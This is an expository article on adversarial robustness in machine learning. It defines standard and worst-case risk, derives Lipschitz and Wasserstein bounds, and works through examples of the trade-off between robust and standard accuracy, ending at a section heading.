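# The cost of robustness: worst-case risk bounds and the trade-off between robust and standard accuracy

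## Standard risk, worst-case risk and the Lipschitz constant

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay correct when someone slightly alters its input to fool it. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label. In a typical case from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a neural network recognises a photograph of a pig but labels an altered copy an airliner, although a person sees no difference between the two. Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, give the network's confidence as 91% for "pig" on the original and 99% for "airliner" on the copy. The copy is the original plus a faint pattern. Random changes of that size seldom fool a network, so an attacker computes the pattern from the network itself, looking for the direction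 in which its error grows fastest.

Engineers can train models to partly resist such changes, but these models are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust classifiers on a public leaderboard with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the attack. Whether this loss can be avoided depends partly on mathematics and partly on what photographs are like, and we need a few definitions to state the question precisely.

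### Risk with and without an adversary

A loss is a number that scores one answer against the true label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The standard risk of a model $f$ is its average loss on unaltered inputs,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the distribution that the data come from. With 0-1 loss, a classifier that gets 4% of pictures wrong has a standard risk of 0.04 and a standard accuracy of 96%.

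An adversary can add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, provided its size is at most the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A norm is a rule for measuring that size, and most of the literature uses one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

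For pictures, the numbers are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Standard digital images store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the adversary move every colour value at once by up to 8 of those 255 steps in either direction. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, with a perturbation smaller than either budget, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

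Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 picture holds 3,072 colour values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). An adversary with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, another common setting, could use it all on one value and shift that value by half its range, or spread it evenly and shift each value by a little over 2/255. Shifting every value by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74. Neither norm matches human sight very well. Turning a photograph by a few degrees makes hardly any difference to a person but changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a guarantee against small $\ell_\infty$ changes need not cover such rotations.

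The worst-case risk of a model is its average loss when the adversary picks the most damaging permitted perturbation for each input separately:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

Worst-case risk is never below standard risk, because the adversary can always choose $\delta = 0$, and the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations is at least the loss without one. Similarly, a larger budget never lowers worst-case risk, because the adversary can still use every perturbation the smaller budget allowed.

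The formula scores the altered input against the *original* label $y$, which is fair as long as the alteration doesn't change the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that the true label has the same probabilities after the change as before it. This assumption seems safe for a photograph of a pig and a budget of 8/255. It fails with a large enough budget, because the adversary could replace the pig with an airliner, and the formula would then penalize the model for correctly predicting "airliner".

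With 0-1 loss, worst-case risk splits cleanly into two parts. The split comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = R(f) + \Pr\big[f(x) = y, \text{ but } f(x+\delta) \ne y \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

The proof divides the inputs $x$ near which the adversary can produce a wrong answer into two groups that don't overlap. Either the model was already wrong at $x$, which standard risk counts, or it was right at $x$ and the adversary can flip the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues call the share of inputs in the second group the boundary error, since these inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the model's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes.

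The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's $\ell_\infty$ comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Its standard risk is therefore 0.064 and its boundary error about 0.183, which add up to a worst-case risk of roughly 0.247. Almost three quarters of the images it misclassifies under attack are ones it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

### The Lipschitz constant and the margin

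How large the boundary error is depends on how fast the model's output moves when its input does. A classifier first computes a score for each class and then returns the class with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a score function $s$ is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input, that is, the smallest number for which

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

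The function $s(x) = 3x$ has $L = 3$, so moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.03. The constant depends on the norm, and it applies to the scores, not the final label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the label jumps at a decision boundary, so no classifier that ever changes its answer is Lipschitz in the strict sense. The term "Lipschitz classifier" means a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz.

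The inequality above must hold for every pair of inputs, however far apart, so $L$ is a global constant. For a local constant, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) define it in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, the inequality has to hold only for points $x'$ within a radius $r$ of $x$. The global constant can be much larger than the local one. For example, a score on the numbers from 0 to 1 that equals −1 up to 0.49, rises in a straight line to +1 at 0.51, and stays there has a global constant of 100. If the data sit at 0.2 and 0.8, its local constant around them at radius 0.1 is zero, and an adversary with that budget cannot change the score. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the limiting case, a function that jumps halfway between two training points. This function has no finite global constant but is flat around both points. A large global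 constant therefore does not prove that a model is fragile, because the effect of an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ depends only on the steepness within $\varepsilon$ of the data.

Whether the adversary succeeds depends on the classifier's margin as well as its steepness. The margin is the gap between the score for the chosen class and the next highest score. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", a margin of 0.6, and that each score has Lipschitz constant 5 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each score can move by at most 5 × 0.031, or about 0.16. In the worst case "cat" falls and "dog" rises by that much, which reduces the margin by about 0.31 and leaves "cat" ahead. In general, the adversary cannot change the prediction if the margin exceeds $2L\varepsilon$. Brau and colleagues give a version for other norms, in which the factor 2 can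 be smaller. For $\ell_2$ it is $\sqrt{2}$ when $L$ bounds the movement of all the scores taken together.

A margin of that size proves that no permitted change alters the model's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Certified robust accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly *and* for which such a proof exists. Multiplying the budget $\varepsilon$ by the steepness $L$ of the loss, rather than of the scores, gives the robustness penalty $\varepsilon L$, an upper bound on how much the adversary can add to the model's risk.

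### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its standard risk, and nothing in that goal mentions an adversary. Adversarial training puts the adversary into the goal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

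where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The inner step, the maximum, attacks the current model. The outer step then changes the parameters so that the attacked inputs cost less. In practice a training program takes a batch of pictures, searches for a damaging perturbation of each, updates the model on the altered pictures, and repeats with the next batch.

The worst-case perturbation is hard to find because a neural network's loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and no efficient method is sure to find the highest. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, moving every colour value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, as though the loss were linear. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues prefer, takes a series of smaller steps and brings the picture back within the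 budget whenever a step exceeds it. To test whether this method misses much higher losses, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended on many different peaks of nearly the same height. This is good evidence that similar methods will not do much better, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out an isolated higher peak that none of the runs came near.

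Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note, because the attack it trains against may not be the worst one. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a finished model is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound, since a model may be robust on an input without anyone having a proof. Computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, which makes it infeasible in practice for large networks.

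### A floor is not yet a trade-off

Someone who knew the data distribution exactly could use the Bayes-optimal classifier without any training. It returns the most probable label for every input, so it has the lowest possible standard risk, meaning risk on unaltered inputs. That risk can still be above zero. If a smudged digit is a 1 in 70% of cases and a 7 in the other 30%, even this classifier is wrong on it 30% of the time. The classifier may also not be robust, so we need to distinguish two costs of robustness.

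One cost of robustness is a floor on worst-case risk, a value that no model in a stated class can go below. Suppose the input is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the label is negative below 0.5 and positive above it, and the adversary's budget is 0.05. A classifier that cuts at 0.5 makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but the adversary can push any input within 0.05 of the cut across it, so the worst-case risk is 0.10. No other classifier does better. For example, the inputs 0.46 and 0.56 have opposite labels, and the adversary can move both to 0.51, where any classifier must be wrong about one of them. All the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 can be paired this way, so any classifier fails on at least half of them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) builds a general theory on this pairing argument. Reaching the floor of 0.10 in this example requires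 no loss of standard accuracy, because the cut at 0.5 is the best classifier by both measures.

A trade-off exists when the model with the lowest worst-case risk has a higher standard risk than the best standard model. Zhang and colleagues construct one by dividing the same line into stripes exactly as wide as the budget, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the stripes and has a standard risk of 0, but the adversary can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its worst-case risk is 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a standard risk and a worst-case risk of 0.5. By the pairing argument, no classifier has a worst-case risk below 0.5, so achieving the lowest worst-case risk here reduces standard accuracy from 1 to 0.5. A fair objection is that this adversary moves inputs to places where the true label is different, which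 Raghunathan and colleagues rule out. The example proves that a trade-off is possible, but not that one is likely for photographs.

Since $R(f)$ never exceeds $R_\varepsilon(f)$, a classifier with zero worst-case risk also has zero standard risk. If such a classifier exists, the data impose no trade-off, and any accuracy that robust models lose must come from the restricted form of the models or from how people train them.

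Researchers disagree about why robust image classifiers lose standard accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off can be unavoidable, even with unlimited examples, when the best predictions depend on many weak cues that an adversary can reverse. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a model that is both accurate and robust can exist, but that training on a limited sample still leads to a less accurate one. Yang and colleagues argue that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust, so better training methods could avoid the loss.

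## How the perturbation budget sets a floor on worst-case risk

The three explanations make conflicting claims about data and training, but they all rely on the same calculation of how much a model's loss can rise when its input moves by at most $\varepsilon$. This calculation gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk of any single model and, for some classes of model, also a floor.

### The penalty for a single model

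Take a model $f$ whose loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the input, whatever the label. Pick one input $x$ with label $y$, and let the adversary add any $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. By the definition of $L$,

$$\ell(f(x+\delta), y) \;\le\; \ell(f(x), y) + L\|\delta\| \;\le\; \ell(f(x), y) + \varepsilon L.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\delta$, so it also bounds the loss under the worst permitted $\delta$. Averaging both sides over the data gives

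$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le R(f) + \varepsilon L.$$

The last term is the robustness penalty. The proof compares each input only with points within $\varepsilon$ of it, so a local constant at that radius can replace the global one.

The bound is useless for 0-1 loss, which jumps at decision boundaries and so has no finite $L$. The usual remedy is a continuous loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. For a classifier that predicts the label, −1 or +1, from the sign of a score $s(x)$, the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y\,s(x))$ is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. The worst-case hinge risk is therefore at least the share of inputs on which the adversary can cause an error. If the average hinge loss on unaltered pictures is 0.05 and the score has Lipschitz constant 5 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a budget of 8/255 adds at most 0.157 to that loss, so the adversary can cause errors on at most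 20.7% of pictures.

That calculation used the constant of the score in place of the constant of the loss. This is legitimate because constants multiply. If the input moves by $\|\delta\|$, the model's output moves by at most $L_f\|\delta\|$, and the loss moves by at most $L_\ell$ times that, so

$$L \le L_\ell \, L_f.$$

The hinge loss, the logistic loss and the absolute loss $|y - f(x)|$ all have $L_\ell = 1$, so the penalty is at most $\varepsilon$ times the model's Lipschitz constant.

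The same multiplication works inside a neural network, which is a chain of layers. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) bounds the network's constant by the product of its layers' constants. For the linear part of a layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The activation function, the nonlinear part, usually has a constant of at most 1. The product can overstate the network's actual constant. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second by the same factor, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 10 in the $\ell_2$ norm, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. For this reason, the product can be a very poor estimate for a deep network unless engineers build the network with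 a known $L$.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), notes that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard in the $\ell_\infty$ norm even for some simple convex losses.

### Linear scores and the dual norm

For a linear score there is nothing to estimate. Let $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where $w\cdot x$ multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the results. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, wherever $x$ is. The most the adversary can add is

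$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, the largest effect that a perturbation of size one can have on the score.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the adversary can move every input value by $\varepsilon$ independently. It does best by moving each value up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, which adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is therefore the $\ell_1$ norm. The fast gradient sign method takes this same step, so it finds the exact worst case for a linear score. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation points along the weight vector $w$ and adds $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$, so the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. For the weights $(3, -4)$, the adversary can add $7\varepsilon$ with an $\ell_\infty$ budget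 and $5\varepsilon$ with an $\ell_2$ budget.

The difference grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear score on CIFAR-10 images gives each of the 3,072 colour values a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is 30.72, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary shift the score by 0.96. The $\ell_2$ norm is only 0.55, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 0.28. Each weight is small, but an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change every colour value by the full budget at once, and the effects add up.

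Whether an exact shift in the score becomes an exact penalty on the risk depends on the loss. Take regression, where $y$ is a number and the model predicts it with $w\cdot x + b$, and use the absolute loss. If the error on an unaltered input is $c = y - w\cdot x - b$, the adversary can push it further from zero by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, whichever side it starts on. The loss on every input rises by exactly that amount, so

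$$R_\varepsilon(f) = R(f) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

Adversarial training of this model is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (a lasso penalty), multiplied by the budget.

The hinge loss is flat once an input is far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary, so the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is only an upper bound on the increase in loss, even though the score is linear. Suppose the adversary can shift the score by 0.5. An input with $y\,s(x) = 0.8$ has a hinge loss of 0.2, which rises by the full 0.5 to 0.7. If $y\,s(x) = 1.2$, the loss rises only from 0 to 0.3, and if $y\,s(x) = 3$, it stays at 0.

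### A budget for the whole distribution

So far the adversary has had a separate budget for each input. In the related field of distributionally robust optimisation, it has one budget for the whole dataset, and the worst-case risk is the highest average loss over all distributions near the original. This covers cases such as a classifier trained on pictures from one camera and used on pictures from another.

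Nearness here usually means Wasserstein distance. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. For an order $p \ge 1$, the distance between the data distribution $P$ and another distribution $Q$ is

$$W_p(Q, P) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\|x' - x\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

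where $\pi$ ranges over plans that match the inputs $x$ in $P$ with the inputs $x'$ in $Q$. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all $Q$ with $W_p(Q, P) \le \varepsilon$. An infinite cost for changing a label keeps the labels fixed.

At order 1, the radius limits the *average* distance that inputs move. An adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of them by 10 and leave the rest alone. Higher orders give more weight to long moves, so at order 2, moving 1% of the inputs by 10 gives a distance of 1. In the limit of infinite order, only the longest move counts, so no input can move by more than $\varepsilon$. Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2024 survey that, on a closed and bounded input space, the worst average loss over the infinite-order ball equals the average of the worst-case losses at each input. Worst-case risk $R_\varepsilon(f)$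 is therefore a special case of the distributional problem.

The Lipschitz bound holds for every order:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; R(f) + \varepsilon L.$$

The proof is much like the one for a single input. Match each input in $P$ with its new position in $Q$. The loss rises by at most $L$ times the distance between them, and the average distance is at most $\varepsilon$. (This is immediate for order 1, and a limit at any higher order implies the same limit on the average.) Writing $R_{\varepsilon,p}$ for the left-hand side, we get

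$$R(f) \le R_\varepsilon(f) \le R_{\varepsilon,2}(f) \le R_{\varepsilon,1}(f) \le R(f) + \varepsilon L.$$

In this version, a local Lipschitz constant is not enough, because a few inputs can move far. Cranko and colleagues use the bound to justify training networks with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. Engineers had often chosen the strength of that penalty by trial and error, and the bound ties it to the size of the shift they want to protect against.

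### When the penalty is exact

The order-1 bound is an equality if the loss is convex and Lipschitz in the input and the input space is unbounded. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues proves this by constructing the worst distributions. The adversary takes a small share $q$ of the inputs and moves each a distance $\varepsilon/q$ in the direction of steepest increase, so that the average distance is $\varepsilon$. The slope of a convex loss never decreases along a line in that direction, so over a long enough distance the loss at each of these inputs rises by almost $L\varepsilon/q$. Multiplying by $q$ gives an average increase that approaches $\varepsilon L$ as $q$ shrinks towards zero. Usually no single distribution reaches this limit.

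The adversary behind this equality is rather strange, since it leaves nearly all the data unchanged and moves a vanishing fraction towards infinity. A small example in the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues shows how much this freedom matters. All the data are at 0, and the loss at a point $z$ is $\max(0, z-1)$, which has $L = 1$. The standard risk is 0 and the Lipschitz bound is $\varepsilon$.

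| What the adversary may do | Worst average loss | With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Move inputs by $\varepsilon$ on average, to anywhere on the line | $\varepsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Move inputs by $\varepsilon$ on average, but never above 2 (for $\varepsilon < 2$) | $\varepsilon/2$ | 0.25 |
| Move each input by at most $\varepsilon$ | $\max(0, \varepsilon - 1)$ | 0 |

In the second row, the adversary's best attack moves a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the data to 2, where the loss is 1. In the third row, the adversary has a budget of 0.5 and cannot move any data off the flat part of the loss. The model and the Lipschitz constant are the same in all three rows.

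Image classifiers violate both conditions of the theorem. Colour values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be moved arbitrarily far, and the loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its input. The penalty could still be exact for a particular network, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

A Lipschitz loss does not guarantee that the inequality holds with equality. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, point out that any number larger than a valid Lipschitz constant is also valid, so equality cannot hold for all of them. The definition here avoids this problem by taking the smallest valid constant, but equality can still fail because the loss may be steepest where the adversary gains little from it. For example, a loss between 0 and 1 cannot rise by more than 1, however large $\varepsilon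 L$ is. Earlier papers therefore added assumptions, such as convexity or a slope that stays near its maximum far from the data, and Chu and colleagues relax several of these.

*When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2026), on distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), gives conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient for the penalty on the average loss to be exact. For orders above 1, the penalty is exact for every data distribution and every budget only if, from every point and for every distance $t$, some move of length $t$ raises the loss by the full $Lt$. The absolute loss of a linear model meets this condition because the error can always grow without changing sign. The hinge loss fails it on its flat part. The convex losses that meet it are the maxima of linear functions whose weights all have the same dual norm.

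At order 1 the test is far easier to pass. It is enough that the average slope from some starting point approaches $L$ as the distance grows along suitable directions. Every convex Lipschitz loss on an unbounded space meets this condition. So do some nonconvex losses, such as one with a hump in the middle that rises at slope $L$ outside a bounded region.

The adversary with a separate budget for each input needs a condition much like the harder one. Its average gain can equal $\varepsilon L$ only if it gains the full $\varepsilon L$ at practically every input in the data. But the loss has to be steep only near the data and only for the budget in question.

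The conditions are stricter again for classification. Huang and colleagues study the score multiplied by the label in two-class problems where the adversary cannot alter labels. They require the reduction to be exact for every risk measure that never falls when losses rise, not just for the average. The score must then be able to both rise and fall at its maximum slope from every input, because the harmful direction depends on the label. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, only linear scores can do this, although the $\ell_1$ norm allows some others. The penalty could still happen to be exact for a particular neural network on one dataset, but equality cannot be assumed for neural networks in general under $\ell_2$ budgets.

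### Tighter ceilings

If $\varepsilon L$ overstates the damage, one way to tighten the bound is to use the slope of the loss at the data. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues gives such a bound for order 2 and a differentiable loss. The penalty becomes $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square slope at the data, plus $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the Lipschitz constant of the slope. A steep region far from any data then affects the bound only through the second term, which is small when the budget is small.

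Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the single number $L$ with a curve. For each distance $t$, the curve gives the most that the loss can rise when any one input in the dataset moves by at most $t$. An order-1 adversary can divide its budget unevenly across inputs, so it may raise the average loss by more than the curve's height at $\varepsilon$. Chu therefore takes the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upward) that lies on or above the first. Its height at $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on what the adversary can add to the average loss. Because the straight line $Lt$ is also concave and lies on or above the original curve, the new bound is never worse than $\varepsilon L$.

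The improvement can be large when the loss levels off. For example, half the squared error, capped at 0.5, has $L = 1$ when the model's own Lipschitz constant is 1. With a budget of 0.5, Chu's formula gives 0.375 instead of 0.5. With a budget of 2, it gives 0.5 instead of 2, and 0.5 is right because the loss can never exceed the cap.

The curve can exist even when the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. The square root of the absolute error is infinitely steep at zero, yet moving the prediction by $t$ cannot raise this loss by more than $\sqrt{t}$. For squared error, whether the worst-case risk is finite depends on the order of the budget. An order-1 adversary can move a share $q$ of the inputs by $\varepsilon/q$ each. As $q$ shrinks, the losses on those inputs grow like $1/q^2$ and the average loss grows like $1/q$, so the adversary can make the average squared error of any linear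 model with a nonzero weight arbitrarily large. Chu shows that the worst-case risk is finite at order 2 and above.

Exact curves are hard to compute for deep networks, so Chu also defines a looser version that one can assemble layer by layer. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 points in the road network. The new bound was below the Lipschitz bound for every budget tested, up to 0.001. An estimate from the gradient alone was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it could not serve as a guarantee. All three figures rose during training as the network fitted the data better. This is weak evidence for a trade-off. The rise would be expected if accuracy required steepness, but an upper bound on sensitivity can rise even if worst-case risk does not.

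### From a ceiling to a floor

The inequality $R_\varepsilon(f) \le R(f) + \varepsilon L(f)$ limits how badly one model can do. It does not prevent that model, or another one, from doing much better. A floor appears when the inequality is an equality for every model in some class $\mathcal{F}$, because then

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R_\varepsilon(f) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big[R(f) + \varepsilon L(f)\big],$$

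and the value on the right is the floor. (Other arguments obtain floors without this equality, either from how sharply an accurate model must change its output or by pairing inputs with different labels.)

The formula also shows when reaching the floor requires giving up standard accuracy. Suppose a flatter model has an $L$ that is smaller by $\Delta L$ and a standard risk that is higher by $\Delta R$ than the model with the lowest standard risk. The flatter model has lower worst-case risk exactly when $\Delta R < \varepsilon\,\Delta L$. If no flatter model in the class meets this condition, the most accurate model is also the most robust, and reaching the floor requires no loss of standard accuracy.

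A very small regression problem shows this happening. The input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target $Y$ equals $X$. The model predicts $wx$, and the loss is the absolute error. On unaltered inputs the error is always $|1-w|$. The adversary can increase it by $\varepsilon|w|$, so

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = |1-w| + \varepsilon|w|.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weight $w = 1$ has a worst-case risk of 0.2. Halving the weight halves the penalty to 0.1 but adds 0.5 to the standard risk, for a total of 0.6. In general, lowering $w$ from 1 to $1 - \delta$, with $0 < \delta \le 1$, adds $\delta$ to the standard risk and reduces the penalty by only $\varepsilon\delta$. For any budget below 1, the best weight is therefore $w = 1$, and the lowest achievable worst-case risk is $\varepsilon$. The standard risk is 0 at that weight, so the same weight minimizes both risks and there is no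 trade-off.

When the budget exceeds 1, shrinking the weight reduces the error from the perturbation by more than it increases the error on unperturbed inputs, so the best weight drops straight to 0. The worst-case risk and the standard risk are then both 1. No other form of model would lower the worst-case risk, because the adversary can now move both +1 and −1 to the point 0, where any prediction is wrong by at least 1 on average.

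Below a budget of 1, however, the floor applies only to straight lines. The predictor $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ returns +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can move the input +1 no lower than 0.8, where the prediction is still +1, so the worst-case risk is 0. Like the jumping function in the previous section, this predictor has no finite $L$ but is flat near the data. A line through the origin with slope 1.25, cut off at −1 and +1, has no jump and is also correct everywhere within 0.2 of the data. Its $L$ is 1.25 and its Lipschitz bound is 0.25, but its true worst-case risk is 0.

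The example also shows why a small global constant is not the same thing as robustness. Suppose a predictor, straight or curved, has constant $L$. The adversary can move +1 to $1-\varepsilon$ and −1 to $-(1-\varepsilon)$. These two points are $2(1-\varepsilon)$ apart, so the predictions at them differ by at most $2L(1-\varepsilon)$, although they ought to differ by 2. The average error is therefore at least

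$$1 - L(1-\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this floor is 0.2 for predictors with $L = 1$, 0.12 for $L = 1.1$ and 0 for $L = 1.25$. A predictor must be steeper between the two groups of data to be flat around each of them, so limiting $L$ too strictly would make the best available predictor less robust.

The escape works because the adversary has a separate budget for each input. With an order-1 budget, which limits only the average distance, the adversary can push a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs just across zero, a distance of about 1 each. The predictor $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ is then wrong by 2 on that share, so its worst-case risk is $2\varepsilon$, twice that of the straight line. No predictor can do better than $\varepsilon$ against this adversary, because it can move a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the inputs, half from each side, to the opposite point while keeping their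 old labels. The best response is still to predict the majority label at each point, which is wrong by 2 on every input that moved, or $\varepsilon$ on average. This floor exists only because the adversary is allowed to turn one input into another with a different correct answer.

### A floor with a trade-off

In a second regression problem, with noise and a continuous input, the most accurate model is no longer the most robust. Let $X$ be standard normal, and let $Y$ be $X$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The model again predicts $wx$, but the loss is now squared error.

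On an unaltered input the error is $c = (1-w)X + \text{noise}$, which is normal with variance

$$\tau^2 = (1-w)^2 + 0.25.$$

This variance is the standard risk. It is lowest at $w = 1$, where only the noise remains. The adversary enlarges the absolute error from $|c|$ to $|c| + \varepsilon|w|$, so the worst-case risk is the average of $(|c| + \varepsilon|w|)^2$. The average of $|c|$ for a normal error is $\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.798\,\tau$. Expanding the square gives

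$$R_\varepsilon(w) = \tau^2 + 2\varepsilon|w|\,\tau\sqrt{2/\pi} + \varepsilon^2 w^2.$$

The penalty is exact, but it is not $\varepsilon$ times a Lipschitz constant, since squared error has no finite one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $w = 1$, the three terms are 0.250, 0.160 and 0.040, for a total of 0.450. Worst-case risk is lowest at $w \approx 0.909$. At $w = 0.91$, the terms are 0.258, 0.148 and 0.033, for a total of 0.439. The robust model therefore has about 0.008 more standard risk and about 0.011 less worst-case risk than the model with $w = 1$.

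| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Best robust weight | Standard risk at that weight | Worst-case risk at $w=1$ | Lowest worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.252 | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| 0.2 | 0.909 | 0.258 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.323 | 0.899 | 0.787 |

The trade-off is slight for small budgets and becomes substantial at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the standard risk is 29% above its minimum. But most of the worst-case risk remains whatever weight is chosen. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the adversary adds 0.200 to the risk of the most accurate model, and the best robust weight removes only about a twentieth of that increase.

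The two examples differ in the shape of standard risk around its minimum. In the first, standard risk has a sharp corner at $w = 1$ and rises at a rate of 1 as the weight moves away, so under a small budget any move raises standard risk by more than it lowers the penalty. In the second, standard risk is smooth at its minimum. Reducing the weight by a small amount $h$ raises standard risk by only $h^2$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it lowers the penalty by about $0.24h$, which is larger when $h$ is small enough. The same comparison holds for every positive budget, so there is always some trade-off.

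The best weight is much the same when the adversary has a single order-2 budget for the whole distribution. For this kind of loss, Chu and colleagues list conditions under which the worst-case risk is exactly $(\tau + \varepsilon|w|)^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this risk is 0.490 at $w = 1$ and falls to 0.476 at the best weight, about 0.90. Both values are higher than those for separate budgets because this adversary can concentrate its budget on the inputs where it does the most damage.

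The floor of 0.439 holds only for predictors of the form $wx$, and a curved predictor might go lower. The trade-off does not depend on that restriction. With unlimited data, $f(x) = x$ has the lowest standard risk, and any predictor that differs from it appreciably has a higher one. But the worst-case risk of $f(x) = x$ is 0.450, and the line with weight 0.909 has a lower worst-case risk, so the most robust predictor cannot also be the most accurate.

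Neither a shortage of data nor a poor choice of model can explain this result, but the power it gives the adversary is questionable. When the adversary moves an input by 0.2, the best prediction for the new input also moves by 0.2, but the formula still scores the model against the old target. Scoring against the old target is right if the adversary has tampered with a sensor and the quantity of interest hasn't changed, but doubtful if the input really has changed. This scoring rule also violates Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption about labels.

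## The view that the data make the trade-off unavoidable

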